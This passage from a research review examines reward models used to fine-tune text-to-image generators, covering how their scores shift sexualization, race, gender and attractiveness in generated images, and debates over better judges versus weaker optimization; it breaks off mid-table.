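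Visual context seems to reduce the effect. The gaps linked to occupations were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and backgrounds indicate the job, than in CausalFace, which shows only faces. A generator's picture of a doctor will usually include a coat and a hospital, so tests on faces alone may overstate how strongly gender affects the score during training.

### What changes when the weights change

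*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) includes figures on sexual content before and after fine-tuning, although it addresses a different question. The paper introduced Diffusion-KTO, a training method that needs only a "like" or "dislike" for each picture. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (a different team from the one behind GenArena) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a version of the preference dataset behind PickScore. In a safety appendix, they ran a CLIP-based NSFW checker on pictures from three generators.

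| Generator | Flagged, Pick-a-Pic prompts | Flagged, HPSv2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| After Diffusion-KTO | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| After Diffusion-DPO | 5.8% | 1.3% |

Li and colleagues call the increase marginal. It is small in percentage points, but 5.8% is almost a third more than 4.4%. They don't give margins of error or say how many pictures they checked. If they checked 2,500 per generator, as in their main automatic comparison, the difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Chance could then easily explain the rise of 1.0 point, but would be a somewhat less likely explanation for the rise of 1.4 points. All four comparisons differ in the same direction, which is slight further evidence that the increase is real.

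These increases are far smaller than the 19 points that PickScore caused for female subjects through ReNO, but the experiments differ in almost every respect. ReNO optimizes each picture separately against the judge's score, while Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO train on fixed human choices without a judge and penalize movement away from the base model. The prompts and classifiers also differ. The results from Li and colleagues show what the preference data may do to a generator, but not what PickScore would do as a training signal. Replacing the judge with direct human choices might not solve the problem, since the people who made those choices may have favored sexualized pictures.

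Abdel Magid and colleagues report that an earlier audit, Concept2Concept, found child sexual abuse material in the Pick-a-Pic dataset.

The closest evidence on how fine-tuning affects race and gender concerns video. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a faster version of the video generator VideoCrafter-2 using three image judges, HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Unlike ReNO, fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, so this experiment tests what a generator learns from a judge.

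Cai and colleagues traced the bias from the human choices in Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2, the dataset behind the HPS judges, to the scores of the judges trained on those choices, and then to the videos made before and after fine-tuning. Their prompts described a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking, fishing or praying, in a fixed setting. One version said only "a person", and another named one of seven ethnic groups but no gender. Three VLMs then labeled the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video, and a vote decided the final label. Cai and colleagues used three models because individual VLMs were unstable and sometimes reported attributes that weren't there.

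They found that the human choices in both datasets strongly favored white people and were not neutral about gender. The judges inherited and amplified these preferences. After fine-tuning, the balance between men and women shifted with the judge's gender preference, and ethnic groups were still represented unevenly. The person's apparent gender and ethnicity also became more consistent from frame to frame. This consistency is desirable in a video, but it also makes stereotyped portrayals more stable.

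Cai and colleagues also changed the mix of people in the judge's training data and found that this could steer the videos toward a different balance. This supports the claim that the judge causes the shift, because an effect of fine-tuning in general would not depend on the judge's data.

This evidence is limited because a video generator may not respond to a judge in the same way as an image generator. The labels also come from VLMs that could choose only "man" or "woman", and a change in visual style might affect how they label the same person. But the video experiment is a better test of the claim about training than the ReNO experiment, and both have the same main finding, that preference judges favor white people.

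### Judges meant to make generators safer

Since a judge can push a generator toward sexual content, it should also be able to push the generator away from it. A developer could lower the score of any picture in which a classifier finds nudity. But this penalty depends only on what the classifier detects, and a generator can avoid it in unwanted ways.

Two experiments by Clark and colleagues illustrate the risk, although neither was about safety. In one, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to avoid people, using an object detector as the judge. Before training, most pictures of a farmers' market had people in the background. Afterward, the pictures showed only vegetables. A safety judge could have the same effect by accident if leaving people out were the easiest way to avoid nudity. In the other, they trained the generator to draw an animal, such as a mouse, that an image classifier would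 label as a cat. It learned to give the animal a catlike texture while mostly keeping its shape. A generator trained against a nudity classifier might likewise change surface features that the classifier relies on, without removing the nudity.

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, ran into a similar problem when they tried the simplest safety score. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with descriptions of nudity and rewarded it for pictures that CLIP rated as unlike the prompt. The average score from NudeNet, a nudity detector, fell from 0.99 to 0.018. But the pictures lost their structure and no longer matched any prompt, because a meaningless picture is also unlike a description of nudity.

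Their own method changes the description against which the judge compares the picture. It uses HPSv2, whose ordinary score is $z_I \cdot z_T$, the similarity between its vectors for the picture and the prompt. Kumar and colleagues first wrote a few safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and a few explicit ones. The difference between the average vectors of the two groups, scaled to length 1, gives a safety direction $v$. If a prompt's vector points away from $v$, the program treats the prompt as unsafe and calculates the score as

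$$r = z_I \cdot \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\|z_T + \alpha v\|}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. The generator still receives the original prompt, but the judge compares its picture with a safer version. Training uses the group-relative method.

The denominator is the same for every picture made from one prompt, so group normalization removes it. What remains is

$$z_I \cdot z_T + \alpha\,(z_I \cdot v)$$

This is the ordinary score for matching the prompt, plus half of a score for resembling the safe phrases more than the explicit ones. The method therefore still rewards a picture for matching an unsafe prompt, and it works only if the safety term outweighs this reward when the two conflict. The safety term is in effect a second judge built from the first one's vectors, so its scores depend only on what HPSv2 associates with the chosen phrases.

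The training prompts were about 1,900 descriptions of nudity and more than 7,100 ordinary prompts about objects, colors and positions. Kumar and colleagues tested the resulting model on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts designed to produce inappropriate pictures. They used NudeNet to count exposed body parts and another classifier, Q16, to detect seven kinds of inappropriate content, including violence and self-harm. They also tested a variant that relied only on unsafe phrases. The column for explicit parts adds up the published counts for breasts, genitals and buttocks.

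| Generator | All body parts detected | Explicit parts only | Inappropriate pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | 48.9% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 31 | 4 | 18.07% |
| Variant with unsafe phrases only | 15 | 3 | 33.43% |

The reduction in nudity is very large, and neither classifier supplied the training score. However, the paper's abstract presents 15 detections and 18.07% as results of one method, while its tables show that they came from two different versions. This matters little for nudity, since most of the remaining detections are feet, bellies and armpits, but it matters more for other harmful content. The version with the fewest nudity detections did much worse there, so training against one kind of unsafe picture doesn't guarantee equal protection against others.

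The main version still followed ordinary prompts. Its GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%, though many of the training prompts resembled that test. When Kumar and colleagues trained only on descriptions of nudity, the score was 44.12%, so the safety training itself did no measurable damage. The choice of phrases had a much larger effect. A version with a longer and more varied list scored only 10.8%.

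One measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), did worsen, rising from 37.35 to 52.28. FID compares a set of generated pictures with real photographs. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to training on generated pictures and argue that it doesn't indicate poor quality. Another possibility is that the generator learned to make the vivid, less photographic pictures that HPSv2 usually scores highly. Kumar and colleagues report no human ratings that could settle the question.

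The experiments covered only Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was already an old generator by 2026. Kumar and colleagues also tested unsafe prompts reworded with synonyms or negations, but they measured only whether the prompt's vector moved in the safe direction and did not generate pictures from the reworded prompts. They did not check whether training changed the race or gender of the people in the pictures. That check would have been worthwhile because the score comes from HPSv2, and in the ReNO experiment more pictures changed from non-White to White with HPS than with any other judge.

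The method may also not prevent the kind of sexualization that Abdel Magid and colleagues found. In the paper's main formula, the safety term applies only to prompts that the program classifies as unsafe, but the pseudocode applies it to every prompt. If the main formula is right, images for a prompt such as "a woman holding a suitcase" would get the ordinary HPSv2 score, with nothing added to discourage the generator from removing her clothes.

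## When the human ratings behind a judge are skewed

A pairwise test counts a judge as right when it agrees with the human label, so if the raters and the judge share an error, that error counts as a success. Agreement with the raters is therefore evidence of a good judge only if they chose the pictures that training should favor.

### Three standards for the better picture

"Better" can mean that raters choose a picture, that it does better on the criterion they were told to rate, or that it fits the user's prompt better. The three often agree, but not always. Suppose the prompt is "a tired old fisherman" and the instructions ask for the picture of higher technical quality. One picture shows a lined, weary face and the other a handsome man of thirty, both equally sharp. If most raters choose the handsome man, they have chosen a picture that is no better technically and doesn't match the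 prompt.

Training a preference model aims only at the raters' choices. Its loss is smallest when the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of those choices:

$$r(x_1, c) - r(x_2, c) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who choose $x_1$ over $x_2$. In an invented example, 60% of raters choose the more attractive of two faces that are otherwise equally good. A perfectly trained judge then scores the attractive face higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the test labels follow the majority, this judge's accuracy is 100%.

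Now suppose the base model draws attractive faces in 20% of its pictures. By the exponential formula for training with a KL penalty, the optimal model draws them in 27% of pictures when $\beta$ is 1 and in 94% when $\beta$ is 0.1. Training can therefore greatly amplify a mild preference of the raters even when the judge predicts their preferences accurately.

### What the instructions tell raters

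The datasets behind the three best-known families of preference model put different questions to their raters.

| Dataset | Who chooses | What they choose by | When looks and prompt conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | Users of a web app, for prompts they wrote | Their own preference | No rule |
| HPD v2 (HPSv2) | Paid contractors | Aesthetic appeal, covering image quality and match with the prompt | Looks usually win |
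| ImageReward | Annotators from a professional company | Match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | Fidelity and harmlessness usually win |

Pick-a-Pic's ratings come closest to capturing the user's purpose because the users rated the images themselves. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) report in *Pick-a-Pic* that PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy. Expert raters, who were the researchers' friends and colleagues, scored 68.0%, and guessing scored 56.8% because ties earned half a point. The researchers call PickScore's result superhuman, but they note that the experts didn't know what the user had in mind. The clicks don't record why users preferred an image, though, and Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose a more pleasing picture than CLIP did, sometimes one that was less faithful to the prompt.

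Under the HPD v2 guidelines, a picture that is clearly superior in aesthetic appeal and fidelity should rank higher even if the other matches the prompt better (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*). In one example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a clean picture that gives the cat elf ears instead ranks above a blurry one with severe structural faults. Prompt match decides the ranking only when the pictures look about equally good. This rule may be part of the reason several generators got worse at following prompts after training on HPS judges.

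Wu, Hao and colleagues also had ChatGPT shorten many of the prompts to remove contradictory or fashionable style words. For example, it reduced a prompt for a Renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis to a request for a regal depiction of her. This made the raters' job easier, but it probably left the judge with fewer examples of how to score images when a user asks for an unusual style.

In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), raters scored each picture from 1 to 7 for match with the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, and then ranked the set. The raters' guidelines put fidelity and harmlessness above match with the prompt in most cases, except when a picture matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse otherwise. They also count a picture as harmful if it causes "psychological discomfort". A rater who applied that rule strictly could rank a calm picture above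 a frightening one even when the prompt asked for horror.

Some later projects changed what they asked raters. *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reuses the HPD v2 guidelines but lets raters favor the better-looking picture only when the other one matches the prompt just slightly better. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), which introduced the judge MPS, collected separate ratings for aesthetics, match with the prompt and detail, plus an overall one. The raters for *HPSv3++* picked a best and a worst picture twice, once for following the text and once for aesthetic quality. Developers can see from separate answers when these standards conflict, which they can't see from a single overall choice.

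### Ranking faces by quality

People asked to judge only image quality may let other things affect their answers. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people rank attractive faces as better pictures. They recruited 51 participants online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and two came from a generator trained on that collection. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the rest by their "aesthetic preference". All participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

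The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so that faults of the generator couldn't affect the result. For each participant, Mannering and colleagues averaged the difference in attractiveness between the photograph ranked higher and the one ranked lower. Under both wordings, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive (p = 0.0018 for fidelity, p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Participants also tended to favor faces they found trustworthy, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity had no significant effect. Participants who took longer showed somewhat less bias, but this could be due to chance.

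A person's aesthetic preference can include a preference for attractive faces, so the result for aesthetic preference is not an error. The fidelity result matters more because it means that people asked to rate one quality partly rated another. Even carefully instructed raters can therefore train a judge on the wrong quality.

Participants in the study rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had just favored. The real photographs may also differ in quality, for example if the more attractive faces tended to have better lighting. None of them had the dataset's "blurry" label, but that rules out only the most obvious difference in quality. The study had 47 participants and used faces from one celebrity dataset, so it cannot show how large the effect is among raters in general, or for pictures where a face is a small part of the scene.

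### A simulated leaderboard

Developers often cite Elo ratings from public leaderboards as independent evidence that a generator has improved. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a leaderboard from their participants' rankings. They took the less attractive real photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set and treated the two groups as rival generators. Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces averaged 1562 and the photographs 1438, a gap of about 124 points. In the Elo system, a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected share of wins of

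$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 124 means winning about 67% of comparisons. The wording of the question made little difference, with a gap of 117 points for fidelity and 131 for aesthetic preference.

When they reversed the selection, the photographs led by only 12 points, a win rate of 52%. But the first selection was more extreme, with an average difference in attractiveness of 34 points, compared with 10 in the second. In a further analysis, the photographs' ratings generally rose with their attractiveness relative to the generated faces.

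Mannering and colleagues present these as constructed scenarios that reveal a vulnerability, not as a measurement of any existing leaderboard. The gap may also overstate the effect of attractiveness, because the more attractive of two generated faces probably often has fewer distortions, so picking it also selects for quality.

### Attractiveness in the judges' scores

To see whether judges have the same tendency, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ faces with a program that strengthens or weakens one labeled attribute at a time, such as a pointed nose or pale skin. They edited each face at four strengths for each of 40 attributes, which produced 16,000 pictures. They gave the prompt "a photo of a face" to every judge that needed one, and measured how closely each judge's score followed the strength of each edit.

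| Judge | Attribute most strongly linked to the score | Correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes | −0.39 | 0.30 |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | Blond hair | 0.37 | Not in top five |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup | −0.33 | Not in top five |

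Attractiveness was the strongest correlate for four of the five preference models. For MPS, it tied with a pointed nose to two decimal places. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, but CLIP itself showed no such pattern. This suggests that the link comes from the human choices and not from CLIP's original training.

The link was weakest for ImageReward among the five judges. When a language model wrote a specific description for each picture, the link disappeared for ImageReward but only shrank for the others. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's rating instructions, which put the least emphasis on personal taste, may explain this. Their explanation fits the wording effect in their study, but ImageReward also differs from the other judges in its underlying network and training pictures, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions.

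An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change its age, makeup or sharpness, so Mannering and colleagues also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data included both real and generated pictures. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a separate collection of faces with beauty ratings. In a regression with a penalty that drops weak predictors first, "attractive" remained by far the longest of the 40 CelebA-HQ attributes. The link therefore also appears in unedited photographs, though attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in score.

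### Asking for an unattractive face

A judge's preference for attractive faces matters most when a prompt asks for something else. Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO, which adjusts only the starting noise, on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", with HPSv2.1 as the judge. Each generator made 5,000 pictures. A separate network, trained on human labels, predicted each face's attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

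Before optimization, the generator PixArt-α followed the prompt, and its images had a predicted attractiveness of 0.15. After 20 steps, predicted attractiveness had risen to 0.87, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, which initially followed the prompt less well, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The judge received the prompt as input throughout but still gave higher scores to images that contradicted it. The network that predicts attractiveness is right on only 81% of CelebA's yes-or-no labels, but its errors can't explain a rise from 0.15 to 0.87.

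Two experiments changed the generator's weights, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a face generator on PickScore for three epochs each. Predicted attractiveness tended to rise in both, and the faces became younger and more often female. The face generator's output also shifted toward white faces, as in the experiments on race and gender. Sample pictures show fewer artifacts, so fine-tuning improved the images in some ways while narrowing the range of faces.

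Mannering and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that preference alignment effectively removes the ability to generate unattractive faces. ReNO doesn't change the generator's abilities, and they report no test of the fine-tuned generators on the "unattractive" prompt.

### Removing attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For prompts that don't mention it, they replace the judge's score $S$ with

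$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

where $A$ is the predicted attractiveness of the face. They choose the two coefficients (unrelated to the KL penalty's $\beta$) to minimize

$$\|S - \hat{S}\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when the two are statistically independent.

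The trial used 10,000 faces from each of five generators, 1,000 to set the coefficients and 9,000 to test them. Before the correction, the correlations between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across four judges. Afterward, none was above 0.11. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The original correlations were well below those for the edited faces, presumably because ordinary pictures differ in many other ways.

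This shows that the correction is easy to make, but not that it produces a better training signal. Subtracting a multiple of $A$ is bound to lower the correlation with $A$. Distorted faces also tend to look unattractive, so the correction may reduce the penalty for distortion. Settling this would require fine-tuning a generator on the corrected score and having people check its pictures for fidelity. The correction also doesn't fix the skew in the ratings themselves, and Mannering and colleagues consider the effect of wording their more durable finding.

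### Pictures that are meant to be ugly or sad

Faces are one case of a wider conflict between general taste and a specific request. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested judges on prompts that ask for qualities most people dislike, such as clashing colors, poor lighting or a bleak mood. They had a VLM rewrite 300 ordinary captions to include two to four such qualities. Generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. Each judge saw the rewritten prompt and scored both pictures.

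A large VLM set the right answer by picking the picture closer to the rewritten prompt. Its choices agreed well with human ratings (kappa of 0.80, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). BLIP chose the right picture 96.5% of the time, CLIP 91.3%, PickScore 85.1% and ImageReward 76.2%. HPSv3 chose it only 38.1% of the time, so it usually scored the conventional picture higher than the one the prompt described. Since CLIP and BLIP did well, the prompts were not too hard for small models.

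The HPS series shows that a judge can become less useful to the user even as it agrees more with raters. On the HPD v2 test set, Wu, Hao and colleagues measured 77.6% accuracy for the first HPS and 83.3% for HPSv2. HPSv3 did better than HPSv2 on the human-labeled pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2. But on Guo and colleagues' prompts, accuracy fell from 83.5% for the first HPS to 56.5% for HPSv2.1 and 38.1% for HPSv3. Agreeing with people doesn't have to lead to this decline, since PickScore agreed with the HPD v2 raters 79.8% of the time and still did well on Guo and colleagues' prompts.

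Tests of mood produced a similar result. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, and gave the judges a prompt for the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose the angry face over the happy one only 19% of the time. ImageReward did so 55% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP, the network ImageReward was built from. ImageReward's raters were told to mark down pictures that cause discomfort, which could explain some of that drop.

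These preferences also appear in generators after fine-tuning. The table shows how strongly BLIP recognized the requested emotion in faces from three versions of FLUX.1-dev, averaged over 30 prompts for each emotion.

| Generator | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
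| Trained with Pref-GRPO | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The version trained on HPSv2.1 got better at happy faces and much worse at the other three emotions. In about 64% of cases, its picture from the rewritten prompt was also no closer to that prompt than its picture from the original caption. This is stronger evidence than the ReNO result because the weights changed and the prompts explicitly named the emotion. The effect of training on PickScore was less clear. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made more conventionally attractive pictures afterward, but its success rate on the rewritten prompts did not fall significantly.

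Generated pictures might contain accidental flaws along with the requested ones, so Guo and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on 2,928 photographs with intentional blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects. For each photograph, they generated a clean picture of the same subject from a prompt that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both against a prompt that asked for the effect, and the clean picture still got 5.9 points more on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15.

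### The case for pleasing most users

A developer could reply that none of this is a fault. Guo and colleagues themselves say that the judges find pictures people like, as their makers claimed. Most people who ask for a portrait may well want an attractive one, and a company can reasonably give it to them. Xu and colleagues state this aim for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, whose portrait judge exists partly to optimize facial attractiveness. If pleasing most users is the true objective, a preference for attractive faces under a neutral prompt is not misalignment. The preference still affects how to interpret the generator's later 78-point gain in an online arena, since some voters may have been responding to the faces rather than the quality of the pictures.

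This defense works for defaults but not for explicit requests. If someone asks for an angry face, other users' tastes are no reason to give them a calm one. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste until the user asks for something else. They also point out that Google's Nano Banana does well on both conventional and unconventional prompts, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them.

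There may also be no single correct score for a judge to learn. Two of ImageReward's annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs. For HPD v2, agreement was 78.1%, but only 65.2% when the pictures came from two similar versions of Stable Diffusion. Wu, Hao and colleagues note that it is usually hard to tell whether such disagreement is noise or a real difference in taste. HPSv2's accuracy of 83.3% exceeds the agreement between two people because the judge has learned the average preference, which is easier to predict than any one person's.

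Whether raters disagree because of noise or taste matters when their ratings are used to train a generator. Suppose again that 60% of choices favor the more attractive face. Every rater might lean slightly that way, or 60% of raters might always prefer it and 40% never do. The judge gets the same data in both cases, so it learns the same score. A generator that then draws attractive faces 94% of the time would mildly please everyone in the first case but fail 40% of users in the second.

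Filtering the data doesn't resolve this. *HPSv3* (2025) had 9 to 19 people compare each pair in its main dataset and trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence. Raters first had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. These steps remove careless answers, but, as Guo and colleagues object, they also remove the pairs on which tastes differ. The judge still has to score such pictures when it trains a generator. The alternative is to stop averaging across raters, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does. It fits a separate reward for each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices and tests it on 50 held-out choices from that user. This suits people with many recorded choices but offers little to new users.

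### What a validated judge is valid for

High pairwise accuracy shows that a judge can predict how a particular group of people answered a particular question about a particular set of pictures. Whether that makes it fit to train a generator depends on the developer's objective. If the product is meant to please most users by default, agreement with a broad sample of those users is close to the right test. A developer who also promises that the generator will follow unusual requests needs other evidence, because a judge that favors attractive images over ones that match the prompt will score well against raters who do the same.

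One informative check is to keep two pictures fixed and change the prompt. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of how well a picture matches the prompt and a general appeal that doesn't depend on the prompt. Let the matching picture gain $m$ from its match, and let the happy face have $a$ more appeal than the angry one. The judge then favors the correct picture by

$$m + a \ \text{ for "a happy face"} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m - a \ \text{ for "an angry face"}$$

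If $a$ is larger than $m$, the judge is right about the happy prompt and wrong about the angry one. It would have high accuracy on a test set of mostly cheerful or neutral prompts. If the test set included both prompts for every pair, its accuracy would be 50%, however many people shared its bias.

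## Better judges or weaker optimization

If a generator's pictures get worse while the judge's score rises, a developer can improve the judge or optimize less for its score. Researchers disagree about which matters more.

*RewardDance* attributes the problem to the judge. It argues that earlier judges were too small and used VLMs poorly, attaching a separate scoring layer instead of using the model's own ability to predict words. It proposes scaling judges up and claims that large judges resist reward hacking. Hong and colleagues also attribute the problem to the judges, but they propose adding a check that existing judges lack.

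He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, put more of the blame on training. They argue that a judge trained on a limited set of human choices is accurate only for pictures like those in the set, and that fine-tuning quickly produces pictures unlike them. Because a larger judge would still have this weakness, they conclude that training needs some restraint. Jena and colleagues' proof that unrestrained training ends in a few top-scoring pictures also supports restraining training.

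### What each view predicts

The exponential formula for training with a KL penalty has one factor for the picture's true value, $\exp(v/\beta)$, and another for the judge's error, $\exp(e/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A better judge makes $e$ smaller, and weaker optimization means a larger $\beta$. Halving every error changes the second factor exactly as much as doubling $\beta$ does, but doubling $\beta$ also weakens the first factor, so the generator learns less of what the judge gets right. However, a larger $\beta$ limits the effect of every error, including those nobody has found, while a better judge removes only the errors that its developers managed to correct.

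If the judge is the main problem, a stronger judge should let training run longer before the pictures get worse, and a good enough judge should prevent the decline. If optimization is the main problem, the pictures should eventually get worse with any judge, and limiting optimization should help even with the same judge. Both predictions could be true. To test them together, researchers would need to train one generator with several judges at several penalty strengths and have people rate the pictures throughout. Most experiments change only the judge or only the limits on optimization.

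### Larger judges

The judge in *RewardDance* scores a new picture by comparing it with a reference picture. Before fine-tuning, the generator produces up to 16 pictures for a prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs to find the best ones, which become references. During fine-tuning, the judge receives a new picture, a reference, the prompt and a list of criteria such as object consistency and text accuracy. The score is the probability that the judge outputs "yes" when asked whether the new picture is better than the reference. ReFL then sends the gradient of this score back into the generator.

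The judges were versions of the VLM InternVL with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The last two columns give scores out of 100 from human evaluators, who checked whether the finished generators' pictures showed the key elements of their prompts.

| Judge's parameters | Accuracy, pairs held back from its own data | Accuracy, pairs from public datasets | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
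| No judge | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

This is good evidence that larger judges teach a generator to follow prompts better. *RewardDance* also concludes that accuracy on the public datasets predicts the outcome of training better than accuracy on the judge's own kind of data. Seedream's results support this, since they rise in the same order as the public-dataset accuracies. But FLUX.1-dev's results exactly follow the order of accuracy on the judge's own kind of data, including the dip at 4 billion parameters. Five judges are too few to show which accuracy is the better predictor.

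The choice of reference pictures mattered almost as much as the judge's size. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter judge to the 26-billion-parameter one gained Seedream 3.2 points, and using the best two of 16 pictures as references instead of the worst two gained 3.0.

The claim about reward hacking rests instead on how widely the judge's scores vary late in training. The scores almost stopped varying with the judges of 1 and 2 billion parameters but still varied widely with the largest judge, and *RewardDance* takes this as proof that the generator had not collapsed. That inference is weak because scores can vary when the judge is noisy or some prompts are harder than others, and pictures with different scores can still share the same glossy look. The human evaluators checked only whether pictures matched their prompts, not color, structure or variety. Even the smallest judge improved both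 generators on that measure, so the results do not show that small judges did damage that large ones avoided.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report a more demanding test of scale in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Their judge has 27 billion parameters and was trained on about 5 million human votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. During training, they randomly altered the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation to make the judge's scores less sensitive to such features. They then fine-tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev on this judge's scores alone. The score kept rising, but the quality of the pictures soon leveled off and then declined. The same happened with PickScore, a much smaller judge.

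Scale and data were therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking, which is what He and colleagues would have predicted. Defenders of scale could reply that this judge scores each picture separately through an added layer, a design that *RewardDance* describes as easy to exploit. Settling that would require a long training run with a large judge that compares pictures, and human ratings that cover more than how well the pictures follow the prompt.

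### Judges that write their own criteria

A judge can also be better because it uses the right criteria. RubricRM, the judge built by Kan and colleagues, reads the prompt and two pictures, then writes a short list of criteria, with weights that add up to 1 and a description of what the different scores mean for each criterion. It scores both pictures from 0 to 4 on every criterion and picks the one with the higher weighted total. Here is an example from its training data, for the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot".

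| Criterion | Weight | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera perspective | 0.40 | 1 | 4 |
| Depiction of the theme | 0.30 | 4 | 2 |
| Structural integrity | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Picture B wins because it has the overhead view, although its structure scores only 1 out of 4. A developer can see this trade-off in the list, but a generator trained on the verdict would still learn to make pictures with poor structure, like B.

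To create the training data, Kan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro about 32,000 pairs of pictures, told it which one people had preferred, and had it write criteria and scores that led to that choice. They discarded any example whose total scores contradicted the human label. They trained RubricRM to imitate the remaining examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching Gemini's score differences on each criterion.

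The criteria themselves usually help. When the same 9-billion-parameter model learned only which picture people preferred in each pair, it scored 66.4% on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. When it learned to write criteria from the same pairs, it scored 70.3%, even before reinforcement learning. However, the 4-billion version did slightly better without criteria on one of the image-editing tests.

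These results measure accuracy on labeled pairs, which only roughly predicts training results. The method also cannot correct skewed ratings, because Gemini knew the human choice in advance. If people chose the more attractive face, Gemini had to find criteria that justified that choice. Kan and colleagues warn that RubricRM may inherit Gemini's biases and that training a generator on it may amplify them. They advise developers to audit the judge on the kind of content it will score.

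Other developers use written criteria directly as a training signal. In *RubricRL* (2025), GPT-o4-mini writes the criteria for each prompt, then marks every new picture 1 or 0 on each one. The marks combine into one score. To get a broad list of criteria, the program queries the model several times and shuffles the aspects to consider.

A judge of this kind can still have a blind spot if its list of criteria leaves something out. People appear in about 46% of RubricRM's text-to-image training examples. Each example has 3.9 criteria on average, and about 9.6% of all criteria concern anatomy or pose, or roughly 0.37 per example. That is fewer than one for each example with people, so some pictures of people had no criterion specifically about their bodies. Broader criteria such as "structural coherence" may cover part of the gap.

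### Combinations of judges

Adding several judges' scores together can make up for flaws that any one judge fails to detect, but only when the judges don't share the same mistake. Hong and colleagues show a pair of pictures for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", one clean and one with artifacts.

| Judge | Clean picture | Picture with artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.227 | 0.290 |
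| Grounding DINO | 0.900 | 0.900 |
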